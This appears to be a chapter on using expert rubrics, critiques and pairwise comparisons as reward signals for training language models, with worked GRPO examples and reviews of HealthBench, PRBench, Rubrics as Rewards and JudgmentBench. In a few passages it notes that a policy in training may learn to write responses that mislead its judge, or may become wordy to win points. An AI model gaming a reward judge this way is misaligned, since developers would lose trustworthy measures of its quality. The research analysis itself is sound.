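A reward model can learn to imitate written critiques, or it can write its own to help it decide on a score. HelpSteer3-Preference used the second approach for its generative reward models. In the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, imitating annotators' short justifications lowered accuracy.

Chakrabarty and colleagues obtained a more favourable result for written explanations. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write explanations for their edited pairs, following examples by two professional writers, who had to quote the passages they discussed. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 57.6% on the five test sets when trained on the pairs alone. It scored 67.3% when trained to write an explanation with its choice, and 70.2% when the explanations were included in its training input, even though it received none during the test. Perhaps the quotations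 helped by tying each explanation to particular words. But the smaller reward model, which used no explanations, still scored higher.

NVIDIA researchers later proposed breaking a critique into separate yes-or-no judgements. Their method, *RLBFF* (2025), extracts principles and judgements from written feedback, such as "code readability: no", and uses them to train a reward model to judge whether a response satisfies a given principle. The pharmacist's comment on the original answer would yield "keeps within the daily limit: no" and "warns about other products containing paracetamol: no". Users can choose the principle when they run the reward model, so they could check the same answer separately for dose and tone.

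## Expert-written rubrics as a reward

A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, such as "keeps within the daily limit", each worth a number of points. An expert can write the criteria before any model has responded, rather than drawing them from comments on a finished answer. The expert decides what an ideal answer would contain and what it must avoid, and an LLM judge then checks each response against the list.

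The expert writes the rubric once per prompt, and it can then score any number of responses, including those of later models. Unlike an A/B choice, it gives both answers low scores if both are bad. It can also include points that every response so far has missed.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released the best-known example, HealthBench, in May 2025 as a test of health advice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 realistic scenarios, covering 26 specialties and 49 languages. The doctors wrote separate criteria for each conversation, about ten on average and more than 48,000 in total. Doctors also judged whether sample responses met particular criteria, so that OpenAI could check the LLM judge against their judgments, and wrote their own responses for comparison.

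Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's version of the test, gives an illustrative rubric for a question from a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes. She is about to start insulin, fears needles and low blood sugar, and asks what she should know.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | +5 |
| Gives instructions for safety monitoring | +7 |
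| Addresses the fear of needles | +6 |
| Recommends consulting a healthcare provider about dosing | +4 |
| Makes up clinical information | −8 |
| Gives an overly technical explanation | −2 |

The judge receives the conversation, the response and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the response meets that criterion. If $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

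$$s(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j:\,w_j > 0} w_j}$$

The denominator is the highest possible total, here 22 points. A response that meets all four positive criteria and neither negative criterion scores 1. A single response can score below zero, but OpenAI limits the average over all conversations to between 0 and 1.

Because the points are added together, good features can offset a serious fault. An answer that meets all four positive criteria but includes an invented test result scores 14/22, or 0.64. An honest answer that only explains the insulin and addresses the fear of needles scores 11/22, or 0.5. A doctor who thinks invented results should disqualify an answer would have to set the penalty at 22 points or more.

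### Rules for writing criteria

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, applied the same approach to law and finance, with 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. Of the 182 professionals who took part, the lawyers all had a law degree, and the finance specialists had a master's degree, a Chartered Financial Analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. They worked as follows:

1. An expert wrote a question that they, their colleagues or their clients would ask in real life. In about 30% of cases the question came at the end of a longer conversation with a model.
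2. The same expert wrote between 10 and 30 criteria. For each one they chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a whole number of points within that level's range (8 to 10 for the most important).
3. A second expert reviewed and edited the work and gave the first expert feedback.
4. An automated check looked for criteria that broke the writing rules.
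5. An independent expert marked each criterion in the final rubric as valid or not.

The rules for writing criteria make the judge's task easier. Each criterion covers only one thing, because a response that gives the right dose but no warning would fail a criterion that required both. No two criteria overlap, so a response doesn't lose points twice for one mistake. Most readers should agree on whether a response meets a given criterion.

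Each criterion must also include all the information the judge needs. A judge can apply "Gives a safe daily dose of paracetamol" only if it already knows the safe dose, whereas "States that adults should take no more than 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours" includes the limit. A specialist's knowledge gets into the score mainly through this rule. Negative criteria can also add that knowledge by penalising mistakes that sound plausible. One PRBench criterion penalises any discussion of Section 355 of the US tax code on a question where that section is irrelevant.

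The independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. They were reviewing criteria that someone else had written, so the figure doesn't show how similar two experts' rubrics would be if they wrote them separately. It is also weak evidence about omissions, because an expert who reviews a list item by item may not notice what is missing.

PRBench also limits penalties to 10 points, even for errors that "render the response fundamentally invalid". Suppose a rubric has 16 positive criteria worth 5 points each. A response that meets them all and makes one such error still scores 70/80, or 0.875.

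### How well the judge agrees with experts

A rubric is only useful for training if the judge applies it roughly as the expert would. The usual measure of this agreement is macro F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The F1 score for each verdict combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with how many of the cases that should get that verdict it finds. Averaging the two scores matters because one verdict may be more common than the other. If responses meet 90% of the criteria, a judge that always answers "met" is right 90% of the time, but its macro F1 is only 0.47.

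For HealthBench, OpenAI used this measure to compare judges with doctors on more than 60,000 examples. Its chosen judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another, as The Decoder reported. Akyürek and colleagues found the same in law and finance, where two experts and several models graded responses to 101 tasks:

| Grader | Macro F1 with experts | Cohen's $\kappa$ with experts |
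|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.801 | 0.603 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.802 | 0.605 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.765 | 0.535 |
| Another expert | 0.813 | 0.589 |

The better judges agree with an expert about as well as a second expert does. That is a modest standard, because professionals often disagree on criteria that were supposed to be objective ($\kappa$ of about 0.6). These tests also used ordinary responses, whereas a policy in training may learn to write responses that mislead the judge.

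Agreement on single criteria doesn't show that the total score measures good advice either. When doctors wrote their own responses to HealthBench conversations without AI help, they scored only 0.13, according to Inspect Evals. Doctors who could use models from April 2025 scored 0.48, about the same as the models alone (0.49). *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors' answers with deliberately poor ones that a model had written to satisfy the rubric for an unrelated question. Under the expert rubrics, the doctor's answer scored higher only about 60% of the time.

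Length may explain part of this. Completeness accounts for 39% of HealthBench's criteria, more than accuracy (33%), and a doctor who writes three sensible sentences will miss many of those points. A rubric describes an ideal answer, so it should require more than a busy doctor would write. But it may also give credit for detail that patients don't need, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether short answers lost points for leaving out useful detail or unnecessary detail.

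The 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, covers consultations, documentation and medical research. Doctors wrote the conversations, and about a third of the examples come from their attempts to expose the models' weaknesses. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, doctors scored 43.7 out of 100 even with unlimited time and web access, while GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0. However, OpenAI built both the test and the product and announced them together.

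### From points to a training signal

Training on rubrics usually uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expected reward, which PPO estimates with a value model.

Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day, and a pharmacist writes three criteria:

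- states the limit of 4 grams in 24 hours (+5)
- warns that many cold and flu remedies contain paracetamol (+3)
- suggests extra tablets if the pain is severe (−4)

The highest possible total is 8 points. The policy writes four responses, and the judge checks each one:

| Response | Limit (+5) | Warning (+3) | Extra tablets (−4) | Points | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | 1 | 0.125 | −1.26 |
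| B | no | yes | no | 3 | 0.375 | −0.48 |
| C | yes | no | no | 5 | 0.625 | 0.29 |
| D | yes | yes | no | 8 | 1.0 | 1.45 |

The last column shows each response's advantage, which is how far its score $s_j$ lies above or below the group average, in standard deviations:

$$A_j = \frac{s_j - \operatorname{mean}(s)}{\operatorname{std}(s)}$$

The average score is 0.531. The deviations from it are −0.406, −0.156, 0.094 and 0.469. The mean of their squares is 0.104, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.323. Dividing each deviation by 0.323 gives the advantages.

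Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Let $\rho_j = \pi(y_j \mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_j \mid x)$ be the factor by which the update has changed the probability of response $j$. GRPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_j A_j,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_j,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_j\big)\Big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

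The clip function keeps $\rho_j$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, making response D more than 20% more likely, or A more than 20% less likely, does not increase the first term any further. This prevents one batch of responses from changing the policy too much. The second term is the usual KL penalty.

The rubric scores each response against an absolute standard, but GRPO uses only how the scores compare within the group. If the other three responses in the group were all as good as D, response C would have an advantage of −1.73 instead of 0.29. If every response had the same score, all the advantages would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the rubric.

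Dividing by the standard deviation also removes some of the information in the points. If four responses differ on only one criterion, their advantages are the same whether that criterion is worth 1 point or 10. Within a group, the points matter only when one response does better on some criteria and another does better on others.

A criterion that no response in the group meets doesn't affect the advantages. This limits how much training can gain from an expert's most original criteria. If the policy mentions cold remedies in 5% of its responses, a group of four has a 19% chance of containing at least one such response, and a group of 16 has a 56% chance. If the policy never mentions them, the pharmacist's criterion has no effect, and a demonstration or a rewrite would be more useful.

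### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training in medicine and science, with about 20,000 prompts in each field. Instead of experts, GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones, using reference answers from existing data sets. The paper treats these answers as a substitute for expert supervision, although stronger language models had written some of them.

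One example question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. In the reference answer, a full correction would take 780 milliequivalents, but the recommended initial dose is only about 150. The generated rubric has separate criteria for applying the formula, recommending 150 and explaining why a partial correction is safer.

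The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO and 16 responses per prompt, and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They turned rubrics into rewards in two ways. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately and a formula adds up the weights: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response one rating from 1 to 10. An implicit judge can give a very low rating to a response with one dangerous error, while a weighted sum may not, but developers can't see exactly how the implicit judge weighed the criteria.

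The main baseline was a judge that rated responses from 1 to 10 with no rubric. A second baseline let the judge compare each response with the reference answer. A third used the same four general criteria, such as being correct and concise, for every prompt.

Implicit aggregation worked best overall. Its relative gains over ratings without a rubric were up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its gain over ratings with a reference answer was small. The general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. GPT-4o-mini judged HealthBench responses in both training and testing, so part of the HealthBench gain may reflect that model's preferences. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because its answers are fixed.

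A smaller experiment compared sources of supervision more directly. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which doctors' rubrics were available, and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
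| Generated rubric, from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Doctors' rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a generated rubric alone raised the score by about 8 points, and the two together raised it by 12. Imitating expert answers gave the worst result, so the answers were more useful as a source of criteria than as text to copy. Without reference answers, rubric training scored only 0.3 points higher than ratings with a reference answer, which hardly supports the paper's statement that even its weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" that baseline.

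Training on rubrics generated from reference answers worked about as well as training on doctors' own rubrics, even though the test used doctors' rubrics, which should have favoured the latter. Clinicians had still vetted the reference answers for most HealthBench prompts. The experiment suggests that a good reference answer can replace a doctor's rubric, though developers may still need a doctor to supply that answer.

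How much model-written rubrics need a reference answer depends partly on which model writes them. Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2%, close to the result with doctors' rubrics, while those that five other models wrote without reference answers led to scores between 31.1% and 32.7%.

The points mattered less than expected. Removing the importance labels from generated rubrics raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the negative criteria, called pitfalls, left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models write poor pitfalls because anticipating a model's mistakes takes human intuition and expertise. If so, experts may contribute most by writing these criteria.

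Gunjal and colleagues work at Scale AI, which sells expert data to AI developers, as do most of the PRBench researchers. Gunjal and colleagues' finding that generated rubrics can match doctors' rubrics is somewhat more credible because it does not favour the company's business.

### Finding missing criteria during training

An expert who writes a rubric in advance can't foresee everything a policy will do. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), another study from Scale AI, gives a chemistry example. The question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the only criterion gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. A response that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility in acid gets full marks, and so does one that adds a useful remark about how specific the test is, so the rubric neither discourages the first addition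 nor encourages the second.

Their method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria while training is under way. For each prompt in a batch:

1. The current policy writes eight responses, and a control model writes eight more. The control is either the model from before training or the policy from the previous step.
2. Another language model, o3-mini, compares the responses in pairs, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns the important ones into criteria with points.
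3. The model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The judge scores the responses on the human-written and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

The paper gives a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Let $g_U$ be the update that a complete rubric would produce and $g_R$ the update from the rubric in use. Then

$$\|g_U - g_R\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big\|^2}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{missing}} |w_j|$$

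The error in the update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. If the missing criteria are worth 6 points and the comparison finds one worth 4, the upper limit on the error falls by two thirds. This argument assumes the new criterion belongs in the complete rubric, but o3-mini determines whether it does, and no expert reviews the result.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on general prompts and on physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics problems, for which experts had written an average of 18 criteria each. In the table, the first two columns of results come from training on the expert problems and the last two from training on general prompts:

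| Reward | Expert rubrics | GPQA-Diamond | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.6 | 34.7 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 36.7 | 34.5 | 42.2 | 26.9 |
| Generated rubrics | 37.1 | 36.6 | 39.5 | 28.2 |
| Human-written rubrics | 39.2 | 36.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Human-written rubrics plus new criteria (control from previous step) | 41.5 | 38.1 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

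The new criteria raised the score on expert rubrics by 2.3 points. The test rubrics contained only human-written criteria, and a different model judged the responses, so the gain did not come simply from meeting the criteria o3-mini had added. Comparing pairs also worked better than having o3-mini write new criteria from one response at a time, which gave 40.9 on the expert rubrics and lowered the GPQA-Diamond score to 33.6.

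The largest reported gain, more than 8 points on AlpacaEval, falls to 2.4 points after the adjustment for length. Human-written rubrics raised the unadjusted score on this test from 30.0 to 46.4 but left the adjusted score almost unchanged. Training on lists of things to include seems to have produced longer answers, as training on ordinary preference data often does. Some of the criteria that o3-mini added were about avoiding excessive detail, which may be why they improved the adjusted score.

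Human-written rubrics did better than generated ones on seven of the paper's nine measures. This result benefits a company that sells human data, but it is consistent with the HealthBench experiment, in which generated rubrics matched doctors' rubrics only with the help of reference answers.

OnlineRubrics, like plain comparisons, cannot identify what every response leaves out. Its instructions require o3-mini to base each new criterion on one of the two responses, not on its own knowledge. If no response asks about liver disease, o3-mini has no basis for adding that criterion. The method can find faults and merits that appear during training, but an expert still has to supply the missing criteria.

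### Generated against expert-written rubrics

Several recent methods generate rubrics from existing preference data, which could spare experts from writing them. In *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads a prompt with its chosen and rejected responses and writes criteria that would explain the choice. The researchers then discard rubrics that lead a judge to a different choice from the recorded one. Skalnes and colleagues note that other researchers have extracted general criteria from preference data without checking them against expert rubrics.

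A criterion can lead to the recorded choice without being a reason for it, so agreement with that choice is a weak test. The warm answer gives the right limit for paracetamol and the curt one gives twice that dose, so "States a limit of 4 grams" and "has a warm tone" both lead to the recorded choice and would both survive the filter. A model that knows the safe dose will probably write the first criterion, but that knowledge comes from the model, not from the doctor's choice. When the model doesn't know the answer, it may write the criterion about tone instead. Preference data also can't reveal a criterion that neither response met, so the model would have to add it from its own knowledge.

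Skalnes and colleagues measured how well generated rubrics can stand in for expert ones. They took 105 HealthBench questions, with responses from GPT-5.6-Terra, and had three models write rubrics from the question alone. By the usual measures, such as similar wording or correlated scores, the generated rubrics looked moderately good. The researchers then had the response model edit each response, with as few changes as possible, until it met every generated criterion. They measured how far this helped on the expert rubric:

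$$Q^{+} = \frac{\text{expert criteria met after the edit} - \text{expert criteria met before}}{\text{expert criteria not met before}}$$

If a response fails four expert criteria before the edit and three after it, $Q^{+}$ is 0.25. $Q^{+}$ was 0.11 with rubrics from Opus 5 and not clearly above zero with rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B or DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Edits in the other direction had a much larger effect. Responses edited to fail every generated criterion also failed 55–70% of the expert criteria they had previously met.

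Generated rubrics could therefore detect when a good response got worse, but were little help in improving it. The same pattern appeared when the researchers edited responses to meet one criterion at a time. For 82–87% of the generated criteria that a response initially failed, fixing the failure did not change the response's score on the expert rubric.

The expert and generated rubrics may each contain valid points that the other lacks, because making a response meet every expert criterion also did little for its score on the generated rubrics. These results therefore don't prove that the generated criteria were wrong. The study is also small and involved editing responses, which is different from training a policy. The pattern did not appear for two of the other response models the researchers tried.

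The results seem to conflict with those of Gunjal and colleagues, whose policy scored higher on doctors' rubrics after training on generated ones. The strength of the models could explain the difference. A 7-billion-parameter model makes many mistakes that another model can predict, so a generated rubric covers much of what it needs to learn. GPT-5.6-Terra already meets most of the obvious criteria, and the expert criteria it still fails are mostly missing from generated rubrics too. No study has tested this explanation by training weak and strong policies on both kinds of rubric. If the explanation is right, developers should have models draft the routine criteria and pay experts to add the ones that the best current models fail.

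## Comparisons against rubrics when the same experts give both

Paying experts to write criteria makes sense only if they can say what makes an answer good. Some of their skill may be tacit knowledge, which they can use but not fully put into words. A senior lawyer may see at once that a letter will antagonise the other side, yet struggle to write a criterion that would have caught the problem. If much expert judgement works this way, experts should be better at choosing between two answers than at scoring each against a list of criteria.

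### Evidence from exams

Researchers in education have studied this question for longer than AI developers. In comparative judgement, several judges each compare many pairs of essays, and a statistical model, usually Bradley-Terry, turns their choices into a score for each essay. Thurstone had already proposed the method for schools, but according to the editorial *Validity, reliability and efficiency of comparative judgement to assess student work*, Alastair Pollitt introduced it there in 2004, in the paper "Let's stop marking exams". Judges rely on an "internalised sense" of better performance, as Leech and Chambers (2022) call it in *How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements?*. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, told their examiners that gut reaction was fine and that they didn't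 need to explain their choices.

The main evidence for the method is its reliability, meaning how closely other judges would agree on the order of the essays. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues) combined 49 assessments and found that reliability was generally high but varied a lot. Reaching a reliability of 0.70 took at least ten comparisons per piece of work.

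In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher tested whether comparing essays improves examiners' judgements. They used 150 English exam essays that one group of examiners had compared in pairs and another 17 examiners had marked one at a time. They replaced each real comparison with an artificial one, in which the essay with the higher mark from a given examiner counted as the winner. Scores built from these artificial comparisons predicted the pupils' other English results about as well as scores built from real ones, so seeing two essays side by side had not improved the examiners' judgements. Comparative judgement did better than a single ordinary mark because it combined about 13 judgements per essay and corrected for strict and lenient examiners.

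Examiners took 3.5 minutes to compare two essays and about 7 minutes to mark one. Since each comparison counts as a judgement of both essays, thirteen judgements per essay took about 23 minutes by comparing and over 90 by marking. But two marks per essay, adjusted for each examiner's severity, took 14 minutes and predicted the other results at least as well.

Research on legal exams gives mixed support for rubrics. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviews a German mock exam in which the spread between markers was 5.25 points without a point scheme and 2.94 points with one. In a Polish study, an LLM judge used an exam committee's criteria to score three model-written court judgments and gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

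### JudgmentBench

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using judgments from practising lawyers. The researchers work at Stanford University, at Snorkel AI, which supplies data to AI developers, and at Harvey, which makes AI software for law firms.

Harvey provided 30 tasks from its private BigLaw Bench, along with the rubrics that legal experts had written for them. The tasks include revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour and drafting questions for potential jurors. Each rubric has 2 to 26 criteria, some of which deduct points for faults such as invented facts or irrelevant material.

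To test the methods fairly, the researchers needed to know which answers were better without relying on either method. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 50 versions of an answer to each task at each of three quality levels (excellent, good and intermediate). The prompts differed only in the level specified for analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, nuance and willingness to take a position. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience considered the differences realistic for the work of junior lawyers.

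The 51 lawyers who judged the answers had a median of ten years' experience. Eleven came from two large US firms, and Snorkel AI recruited the other 40. For each task, a lawyer received one answer at each level and either scored all three against the rubric or compared the three possible pairs, with no ties allowed. The method alternated from task to task, so lawyers normally used both methods but never on the same task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons:

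| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgements that matched the intended order (win rate) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The researchers assumed a rate of $125 an hour for Snorkel's lawyers. At that rate, the median comparison cost $4 and the median rubric score about $10, excluding the cost of writing the rubric. The researchers valued all 242 hours of the lawyers' time, including work that the law firms donated, at $48,500.

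Benton and Gallacher's explanation for why comparative judgement succeeds doesn't fit these results. About 17 lawyers judged each task by each method, so comparisons didn't have more judges. Each lawyer who used a rubric scored all three levels, so a strict lawyer would have lowered all three scores.

### Why the two accuracy measures differ

The win rate is how often a single judgement puts the better answer first, with tied rubric scores counting as half. The rank correlation compares the intended order with the order from all the judgements on a task pooled together. With three levels, it is 1 for the correct order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped and −1 for the reverse order, and it averages 0 for random orders.

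Pooling the lawyers' judgments turns the modest advantage of comparisons into a large one. If 17 lawyers each have an independent 67% chance of choosing the better answer, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. If each has a 54% chance, the majority will be right only about 64% of the time. The actual results after pooling were similar. Comparisons put 91% of the pairs of levels in the right order, and rubrics put 57% in the right order.

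Pooling doesn't remove errors that the lawyers share, such as a preference for longer answers. And if a rubric has no criterion for the quality that varies, adding more lawyers will make the scores more precise, but they still won't measure that quality.

The correlation is more useful for ranking models with many judgements per task, but the win rate matters more to a developer who buys one label per pair, because a third of the lawyers' comparisons went against the intended order.

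### How much of the advantage was length

Always picking the longer answer would have matched the intended order of quality in 99.3% of pairs, far more often than the lawyers did. A lawyer with a slight preference for long answers would therefore seem to be recognising quality. The same problem affects the results for LLM judges. All eight tested did better with comparisons than with rubrics, and Claude Opus 4.8 matched the intended order in 89.0% of comparisons. It may judge quality better than the lawyers or just favour length more.

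The lawyers also worked quickly. In half of the comparisons, one answer was longer than the other by about 600 words or more. At 300 words a minute, the reading speed in Benton and Gallacher's study, 600 words would take two minutes to read, longer than the median comparison took. Each answer appeared in two of a lawyer's three comparisons, so the lawyers could skip some rereading, but many probably skimmed.

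To measure the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had 12 lawyers judge 300 of their original pairs again. The excellent answers stayed the same, but Claude rewrote each weaker answer to exceed the excellent one's length by roughly as much as it had fallen short. For example, a 700-word answer paired with a 1,000-word excellent one would grow to about 1,300 words. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

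The researchers then separated the contribution of length, $L$, from that of everything else, $Q$:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Half the difference between the two win rates gives $L = 13.3$ percentage points, which leaves $Q = 7.0$. About 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance was associated with length. This calculation assumes that being longer helps an excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the rewriting changed nothing else that mattered. But a longer answer may contain more useful analysis, in which case part of $L$ reflects real quality. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 57% for the share not associated with length.

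The model's estimated win rate for comparisons with equally long answers is 57.0%, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. The two figures come from different sets of answers, and the researchers did not repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. Rubric scores might have fallen too, so it is unclear how much of the lead would remain.

### What the rubrics missed

The quality levels also favoured comparisons, because the researchers' prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together. Whichever quality a lawyer noticed would usually point to the same answer. Real work is often mixed, and a brief can be thorough but unclear. In a further test, GPT-5.4, rather than lawyers, judged 1,500 pairs of answers with mixed qualities and still did better with comparisons (58%) than with rubrics (45%).

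The rubrics hardly distinguished between the levels. Answers at different levels received the same number of points on a given criterion in about three quarters of comparisons. Excellent answers received more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of cases and fewer in 10.5%. A criterion such as "identifies the filing deadline" can't separate two answers that both identify the deadline, even if one explains the consequences much better.

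Different rubrics might do better. Nagl objects that nobody had checked these rubrics against graded answers, and that real answers differ in which issues they cover, which rubrics are designed to capture. He also describes a study by Cope and colleagues that used 205 real student answers from four US law exams. GPT-5's grades correlated with the professors' grades at 0.78 to 0.93 when it used their rubrics, and at 0.66 to 0.80 without them. That test had the opposite bias, in favor of rubrics, because the professors who set the grades had also supplied the rubrics.

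The results are also weak evidence that comparisons work by drawing on experts' tacit knowledge. If they did, the most experienced lawyers should benefit most from comparing, but in JudgmentBench they benefited least. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience matched the intended order in 55.7% of comparisons and 50.6% of rubric judgements, while those with four to seven years did so in 74.3% and 55.5%. Comparing may be easier than scoring, as Yang and colleagues suggest, or the senior lawyers may have been less impressed by long answers.

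Both companies have an interest in how people read the study. Snorkel AI recruits the experts, so it benefits from the finding that quick expert comparisons are valuable. Harvey has less to gain, since the study makes the rubrics in its own benchmark look weak.

### Ranking finished work and training a policy

Training experiments have generally favoured rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, rubrics worked better than an LLM judge's overall ratings. Viswanathan and colleagues, cited by Yang and colleagues, reported in 2025 that models learned to follow instructions better from checklists than from reward models trained on preferences. JudgmentBench trained no model, and *Rubrics as Rewards* did not compare experts' rubrics with the same experts' comparisons, so their results do not contradict each other.

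A reward used to train a policy also has to stay accurate as training changes the answers, while a ranking only has to order existing answers. A mild preference for length does limited harm in a ranking, but it can make a trained policy far too wordy, as happened with HelpSteer3-Preference.

JudgmentBench's original comparisons would be risky training data because quality and length were so closely correlated that a reward model could not learn whether the lawyers preferred quality or length. Under a rubric, extra words raise the score only if they meet another criterion, although policies trained on rubrics can become wordy too.

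The strength of the model may also matter. The small model in *Rubrics as Rewards* probably failed many basic criteria, whereas all of JudgmentBench's answers came from a much stronger model. Those answers earned equal points on most criteria, which would leave GRPO with little training signal. Rubrics may therefore be most useful until a policy meets most of the criteria, and comparisons after that, for choosing among good answers. Yang and colleagues propose training a separate reward model on each kind of judgement and testing both on new tasks, which would be a first step towards finding out whether this is so.

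### Comparing answers with the criteria in view

An expert can also use a rubric as a guide while comparing responses. *PReMISE* (2026) does this with an LLM judge, which receives two responses and the whole list of criteria, decides which criteria matter for this pair, and picks a winner. A doctor working the same way, with "keeps within the daily limit" on the list, would be less likely to pick a warm answer with a dangerous dose, but could still consider a fault that the list doesn't mention. Developers can use the resulting label in a Bradley-Terry or DPO loss without changes.

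The label still doesn't record which criteria decided the choice. Nagl suggests asking for a reason under each criterion and comparing answers with fixed examples, but notes that nobody has tested this combination. Showing the judge the rubric may not be enough. On the US law exams, GPT-5 did no better when it saw the rubric while comparing answers than when it graded them one at a time.

An answer's rank in a comparison also depends on the other answers in the set, and fixed examples could solve this problem too. In *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing*, Bouwer studied benchmark rating, in which assessors judge each text against examples of known quality. The ratings agreed closely with pairwise comparisons but clustered around the middle of the scale.

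*LegalRewardBench* (2026) starts with the rubric and uses comparisons as a check:

1. Annotators with legal training write a rubric, using a reference answer.
2. A language model scores several responses against the rubric. For tasks with checkable answers, such as predicting a sentence, fixed rules do the scoring.
3. The researchers select pairs with a clear difference in score but leave out those that are too easy.
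4. An annotator checks each pair against the rubric, and the researchers keep it only if the annotator agrees with the automatic ranking.

This produces labels that others can audit, but it discards every pair on which the annotator and the scores disagree. Some of those disagreements are scoring errors, while others may come from expert knowledge the rubric doesn't cover. A developer could instead ask experts to choose before they see the rubric, then to review the pairs where their choice conflicts with the scores. If an expert can name a fault the rubric missed, the developer can add a criterion for it. If the expert can't name one and the chosen answer is much longer, length may have influenced the choice.

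## Choosing experts, measuring agreement and catching what they miss

Comparisons, step labels and rubrics are only as good as the judgement of the people who supply them. A doctor may overlook one wrong dose in a long, fluent answer, or judge the same answer differently a week later, so developers have to test their experts as well as recruit them.

### Finding and testing experts

Credentials are usually the first filter. Wang and colleagues, for example, required degrees and work experience for parts of HelpSteer3-Preference. For an earlier HelpSteer data set, candidates also took a training course and did trial assignments, and only those who passed could join.

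Test tasks can exclude most candidates, as they did for Uesato and colleagues, but a short test is imprecise. Lightman and colleagues used a 30-question test with a pass mark of 75%. Someone who would match only 70% of the labels in the long run has a 28% chance of passing it.

Developers can keep testing annotators during paid work by mixing in calibration items, which are questions the developers already know the answers to. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends such items, along with regular audits, to detect annotators whose standards drift. Calibration items suit questions with a settled answer, such as a drug's maximum dose. When a question has no settled answer, a second expert can review the first expert's work, as in PRBench, but may overlook the same things.

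The expertise also has to match the task closely. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience rate educational videos. One video's narration said that DNA is copied in prophase, when it is copied earlier, in interphase. All 12 accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they didn't know enough biology to judge. Programmers have the same difficulty. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found that contractors with a median of five years' Python experience sometimes didn't know the software library they were reviewing.

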